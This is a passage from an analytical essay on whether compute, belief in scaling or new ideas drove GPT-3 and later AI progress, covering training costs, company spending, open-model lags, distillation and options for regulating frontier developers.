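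The first row of the table would more or less prove Gwern right, because an LSTM somewhat better than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have been remarkable in 2020. He was also writing about recurrent networks in general, while Gundlach and colleagues tested only plain LSTMs, using one layer because it did better than two. They deliberately left out later recurrent designs, some of which might have scaled better.

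But an LSTM might not have worked as well as its loss suggests. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers on the later tokens of a passage, and few-shot learning depends on those tokens because the model has to use examples from much earlier in the prompt. An LSTM could therefore match a transformer's average loss and still be worse at few-shot learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, a sixteenth of GPT-3's limit, so their tests may have understated the transformer's advantage.

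Gwern's word "efficiency" also understates the money involved. If an LSTM needed 77 times as much compute to match GPT-3, training it would have cost OpenAI about $360 million at Li's rates, nearly three times all the donations it had ever received. The run would have taken more than three years on GPT-3's 10,000 processors. The extended curves give a multiple of about 4,000, or perhaps 900 after allowing for GPT-3's poor balance of size and data. At those multiples, the LSTM would have cost between $4 billion and $19 billion.

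Gwern acknowledges that large recurrent networks are much more expensive to train and harder to spread over many machines. He may well be right that one would have worked eventually, but belief and a few million dollars would not have been enough to show it in 2020.

### Why a percentage has no fixed meaning

Readers naturally want to know what percentage of GPT-3's improvement came from compute. Ho and colleagues give an answer, using a method from game theory called the Shapley value. It adds the changes in every possible order, records how much each one improves the model, and takes the average. They credit 60 to 95 per cent of the gains in performance to compute and the rest to better methods. Here are their results for models leading up to GPT-3:

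| Starting point | Share from larger models and more data | Share from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| A recurrent network of 2012 | 81% | 19% |
| An LSTM of 2016 | 89% | 11% |
| A transformer of 2018 | 93% | 7% |

The share of the gain from better methods falls from 19 to 7 per cent only because the comparison starts later, in 2018, when the transformer is already part of the baseline.

The order also matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve AI, describes an extreme case:

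capability = (A or T, whichever is smaller) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so capability is 100, and both then double, which takes it to 400. If the methods improve first, nothing happens until the compute arrives, and compute appears to deserve all the credit. If compute doubles first, capability rises to 200, and the better methods then add another 200. So the methods get either none of the credit or two-thirds of it, for the same two changes.

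*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says Gundlach and colleagues have conclusive evidence that an idea's value can depend on scale. That is too strong for experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the general point doesn't require exact figures. If an idea helps more at larger scale, money and ideas multiply each other's effects, and the gain can't be split into a percentage from each.

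Even the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of sparse transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises about 63 per cent every year as compute grows, without any new invention. It makes no yearly progress relative to ordinary dense transformers, because its advantage over them is always twofold.

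Training data further complicates the division between compute and ideas. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) started from GPT-2's recipe and an open copy of its training text, then trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 on budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy tests, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Choosing and filtering text also takes ideas, though the usual accounts of compute and model design tend to omit this work.

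Patel and Han argue that work on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger runs possible by preventing failures and easing memory limits. A method that allows a run ten times larger could have a compute-equivalent gain of 1 on a small budget and still be essential. Much of OpenAI's engineering for GPT-3 served this purpose.

Ideas can also help people with modest budgets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on an exam-style benchmark fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. This seems to contradict the finding that small models gained little. Part of the explanation may be that a small model can learn from text generated by a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted.

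Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later open-weight OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but does much better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With later ideas, OpenAI could have trained a far better model for the money it spent in 2020.

### Important but not scarce

An input can contribute a lot without being scarce. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer may have been worth hundreds of times GPT-3's budget. But Google had published it in 2017, so OpenAI's rivals could use it too, and lack of access to it can't explain why they held back.

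Belief in scaling became much more valuable once Google had invented the transformer, which helps explain why the bet succeeded when it did. Multiplying the compute by ten removes about 19 per cent of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14 per cent of the LSTM's. A laboratory with OpenAI's conviction and GPT-3's compute in 2016 would have had no transformer to train, and might have ended up with a model roughly as good as GPT-2.

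### Sutskever's age of research

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that the field was returning to research. He said that research led the field from 2012, scaling took over in 2020, and research would lead again from 2026, though these dates could be off by a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that current methods will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing. He thinks models need to learn more efficiently, as people do. He says he has ideas for how to do this but can't discuss them freely.

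Sutskever has a stake in this view. He runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. A lab with less money than the largest AI companies has a better chance if the next advance depends on ideas.

Some evidence from 2026 supports him. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. But developers publish little about how much compute they use after the main training run, so some of the progress that seems to come from better ideas may have come from unreported compute.

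Ideas and compute are hard to separate, which is evidence against his view. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers' private methods matter less for advancing the frontier than for making smaller models efficient. If Gundlach and colleagues' results hold at larger scales, they suggest that much of the measured progress in methods during the age of scaling came from the growing benefit of the transformer, an idea from the previous age of research.

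A new age of research might therefore still need a great deal of compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose advantage grows with scale may help only a little in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. A laboratory that can't afford a large test could discard an idea as important as the transformer.

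## Who can reach the frontier now

GPT-3's final run cost about $5 million at market prices. Five years later, the largest run with a public estimate cost about a hundred times as much, which is still a small part of a leading laboratory's annual spending. Several companies have tried to catch up since 2022. All of them believed in scaling, and some had far more money than OpenAI had in 2020, so their attempts are a better test of whether belief and money are enough than anything that happened in 2019.

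### The price of a run

The largest known run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's. For the cost, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, which rented for about $2 an hour:

246 million × $2 ≈ $490 million

A second method, which spreads the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adds the cost of electricity, gives the same answer. But both methods use the same number of hours, which Epoch AI worked out from xAI's often vague public statements, so an error in that number would affect both.

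Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 but cost about 100 times as much, so each operation was about 15 times cheaper. At GPT-3's price per operation, Grok 4 would have cost about $7.5 billion.

The cost estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are much less precise. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values give a total of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion.

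Nobody outside the companies knows what the best models of 2026 cost. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of that year's leading closed models, so there may well have been a larger run than Grok 4's. Epoch AI had expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, expected a single run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two more years. The higher figure looks unlikely for his own company, which spent only about $10 billion on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026, including the machines that served its customers.

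### The programme behind the run

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research computing with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models. OpenAI's figures are estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

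| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. If these shares apply more widely, a company that wanted to develop only a model like Grok 4 should expect to spend $2 billion to $5 billion on research compute.

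A follower could in theory skip much of the experimenting by copying what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu say that figures from only three companies, with wide error margins, can't settle the question.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, Microsoft's $1 billion investment of 2019 would cover about a week of OpenAI's compute spending. Greg Brockman also gave the $50 billion figure when testifying in the Musk trial, and put the 2017 figure at $30 million, according to a Bloomberg headline reproduced in *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race*.

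OpenAI can't cover this from its income, so it depends on investors. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $10.9 billion, before counting shares given to staff, on revenue of about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Reports of its latest fundraising rely on unnamed sources and disagree about the size of the round. Bloomberg's sources, relayed in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), said OpenAI had received $11 billion by 6 November, as the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. CNBC's sources put the round at $15 billion. Both outlets had earlier reported a target of about $30 billion, so even OpenAI, which had raised $122 billion in March, seems to have found a limit to what investors will give it.

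Anthropic's figures are firmer, because it published them in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Much of that falls due as late as 2045, but Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. It hoped to receive $84.6 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares, enough for about 14 months of payments at that rate.

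Anthropic also comes much closer than OpenAI to covering its costs from revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. Its headline loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year was mostly an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, own the data centres and spend more still. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. In June, Epoch AI expected the five companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations within months, after which even they would have to borrow or draw on their savings.

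### From surplus to shortage

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that a hardware overhang, a surplus of unused computing power, drove the whole AI boom. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and much of that industry could switch to AI when demand came.

Cloud companies no longer have the spare machines that a newcomer with OpenAI's conviction could look for in 2019, so a newcomer today has to outbid Anthropic for computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic relied on short-term commitments for $5 billion of capacity, which cost significantly more than its long contracts. The company named this as a main cause of its operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

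Belief still matters, but it is now belief about customer demand. Amodei had believed in scaling since before GPT-3, but he still had to guess how many people would pay for the result. At a conference in December 2025, he complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks with their spending on compute. He later said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its rivals. The columnist taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, thinks Sam Altman was right to order more compute and that Anthropic will suffer for underestimating demand. OpenAI compared its compute with Anthropic's to attract investors, so the comparison isn't neutral, but Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that it had ordered too little.

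### The companies that tried

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table below gives scores and compute estimates for a few models. Each score is uncertain by several points, and the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
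| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | no estimate | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | no estimate | 158.2 |

**xAI** is the clearest case of a company reaching the frontier through belief and money. Musk founded it in 2023, and within two years it had a cluster of over 200,000 Nvidia processors in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*. That cluster could supply the 246 million processor-hours for Grok 4 in about seven weeks. xAI also changed how it used its chips, using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent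 So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. So a company can buy a place at the frontier quickly. But OpenAI took the lead a month later with GPT-5, which used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4 if the estimates are right. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. xAI didn't know how to get the most out of its machines, and perhaps didn't have enough customers to keep them busy. By September 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, was renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

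**Meta** had money, chips and a long record in AI research, but Llama 4, its 2025 family of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), was disappointing. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, responded with an expensive hiring campaign. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's founder in charge of a new laboratory that recruited from rival companies.

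Muse Spark, that laboratory's first model, scored 155.1 in April 2026, a level Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Meta seems to have gone from an embarrassing failure to just behind the leaders in about a year, after paying to recruit skilled staff. This is good evidence, though not proof, that such staff were the missing input. Meta was also buying chips throughout, and Epoch AI estimates that its laboratory had the equivalent of about a million H100s by the end of 2025, more than xAI and somewhat fewer than Anthropic. A new head with the authority to assign the chips to one project may have mattered as much as the recruits' knowledge.

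**DeepSeek**, a Chinese laboratory, alarmed investors in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best on some tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, which is believable. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Under Denain and Wu's usual assumptions for those chips (a theoretical peak of 989 teraflop/s, 15 to 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour), that much compute would cost between $5 million and $22 million.

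But the $5.6 million, like the usual figure for GPT-3, covers only one training run. DeepSeek's technical report excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. It also prices the processors at an hourly rental rate, although someone had to buy them. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted the sale of such chips to China. Microsoft provided the same number of processors for GPT-3, but they were older.

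DeepSeek began with more chips than most start-ups could have got, and then ran short. In October 2026 it was close to raising $12 billion, according to Nairametrics. This suggests that thrift isn't enough to stay near the frontier, even for the laboratory best known for it.

Z.ai and MiniMax operate on a few hundred million dollars a year. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two of them together, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, the level GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. MiniMax owns no training clusters and rents them instead (ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*). Both companies lack compute rather than belief, and their results suggest that their engineers are skilled. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

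The French company Mistral is short of the same thing. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, and the company has recruited from OpenAI, so it had more inside knowledge than almost any other start-up. It still isn't one of the five laboratories that Epoch AI counts as the most resource-rich frontier developers.

### Last year's frontier is much cheaper

A company that can't lead can often reach the level the leaders were at recently. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months.

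The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity skills and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that both Epoch AI's index and a rival measure from the US government run coding tests in a simple standard setup, without the tools that developers train their models to use. A lag of a few months can also still mean a large gap in ability when the frontier moves fast. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched what GPT-5.4 had scored on a commercial index 3.4 months before, but Anthropic's newest model was already nine points higher.

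Even so, models with last quarter's ability can do a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

The price of using a model of a given ability has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, according to Epoch AI. It also finds that frontier performance becomes available on a home computer's graphics card within a year.

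Training has also become much cheaper. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy reported that he could train a model to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. He estimates that the original run cost about $43,000, so the cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Most hobbyists still can't afford to train GPT-3. Repeating its 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP under the same assumptions as for DeepSeek would cost between $0.4 million and $1.8 million, though newer methods could produce a better model for less. Models on GPT-3's scale are no longer rare. Epoch AI counts 11 with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024, and anyone can download almost half of them.

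Followers save money partly by training their weaker models on answers collected from the leaders' models, a practice loosely called distillation. It needs surprisingly little data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

Distillation doesn't pass on all of the larger model's ability. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. A model with 7 billion parameters distilled from it scored 92.8 per cent on MATH but only 49.1 per cent on GPQA. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in compute by several times but can't close it.

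Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other laboratories that were training on Claude's answers. That share of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue over nine months would be about $2 billion, so these laboratories may be among its larger customers. Anthropic could refuse to sell to them. It already limits one version of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, which prevents laboratories without access from distilling that version.

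### Universities and governments

With a large grant, a good university group could probably pay for GPT-3's final run today, but it could not reach the frontier. Even BLOOM, the most ambitious public attempt, used only €3 million worth of computing time, less than a hundredth of what Grok 4's final run cost. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

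Universities can still do a lot with modest machines. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But some ideas may show their value only in tests too large for a university to run, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. University researchers can also leave for a company, as many do.

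The United States has produced over half of the known large models and China a quarter, which leaves less than a quarter for all other countries combined. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Building a data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Electricity can be hard to get even for companies with the money. xAI appears to have run Grok 4's training mostly on mobile gas turbines. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, though Reuters couldn't verify the report.

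Money alone isn't enough for a state to reach the frontier, either. China has money and plenty of engineers, but American export controls limit the chips it can buy, and its own chipmakers are behind. Chinese laboratories partly get round the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. The Gulf states have bought shares in American laboratories. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI, and investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest round. These investments may earn a good return, but minority shareholders don't decide what the models do or who may use them.

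### If belief was the barrier

Whether the scarce input was belief and money or new ideas affects what governments can do. If rivals held back in 2019 and 2020 only because they didn't believe in scaling, that barrier fell when OpenAI published GPT-3, and everyone has been free to follow since. Gwern came close to this view in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), which described scaling as "merely entry-stakes". Epoch AI discusses a similar mechanism, the "four-minute mile" effect, named after the running barrier that others soon broke once one man had. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes with a fraction of the compute.

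On this view, a government can't rely on dealing with a handful of companies, because each demonstration creates new competitors. A laboratory that wanted to slow the spread of a dangerous ability would have to hide that the ability was possible, not just how it worked.

Epoch AI doubts that imitating rivals is enough to reach the frontier. Even a laboratory that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep advancing. Every company in the table above believes in scaling, yet some are still far behind others. Belief in scaling explains why so many companies now try, but it is no longer a good predictor of which ones succeed.

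### If chips are the barrier

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* argues that large-scale innovation may be closed to all but the best-funded organisations, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls compute the biggest factor in who can compete. This would make regulation easier, because only a few companies would matter and their data centres are hard to hide. Even a nonprofit such as Epoch AI can track the largest ones through satellite images and building permits, and it used satellite images to estimate the size of the Arizona cluster where OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Governments can also restrict chip sales, as the United States does.

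Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute can be a poor guide to ability. In the table, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are under this threshold but score more than 20 points higher than GPT-4, which is over it and scores 126. Better methods and distillation lower the compute needed for a given ability, so the models under a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

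A fixed compute threshold also catches a growing number of ordinary models. In a projection archived by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI expected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, the true number could be four times its projection, because it counts only notable models that developers have announced. To watch only the leading models, a regulator would have to keep raising the threshold, and would then stop covering models that had been at the frontier a year or two before.

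Watching data centres also has limits. Most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories, so a large cluster isn't evidence of a large training run. A company that rents its machines, as MiniMax does, has no data centre of its own to photograph. The cloud company's records would show more, if the government could require it to keep them.

There is therefore a good case for using chips to regulate the first laboratory that reaches a dangerous ability, but not the twentieth. How much that helps depends on whether a few months' warning is enough to prepare.

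### If know-how is the barrier

David Luan argues that hard-won and mostly unpublished knowledge separates one scaling programme from another. If he is right, the movement of people matters most. Anthropic is the best example. Its founders include Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both the GPT-3 paper and the scaling-law paper. They left OpenAI with no model, cluster or customers, and five years later their company was competing with OpenAI for the lead. Meta's recovery after its hiring campaign also fits Luan's argument.

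Higher pay draws people with this knowledge to the companies that already have the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people move the other way, from OpenAI to Mistral for example, but Epoch AI sees no reason to think this helps smaller laboratories much more than large ones.

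Mistral and Anthropic also show that know-how isn't enough without money for compute. Both began with researchers who had worked on famous models, but Anthropic became a leader only as its yearly compute spending rose from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions. Mistral didn't have that sort of budget and didn't become a leader. Know-how seems to have been necessary for both companies, and it probably attracted their investors.

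A government would find it much harder to control people than chips. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Stricter secrecy rules would slow the spread of methods a little, but would also make it harder for outside researchers to check what the labs are doing. They would not affect distillation, which requires only a customer account.
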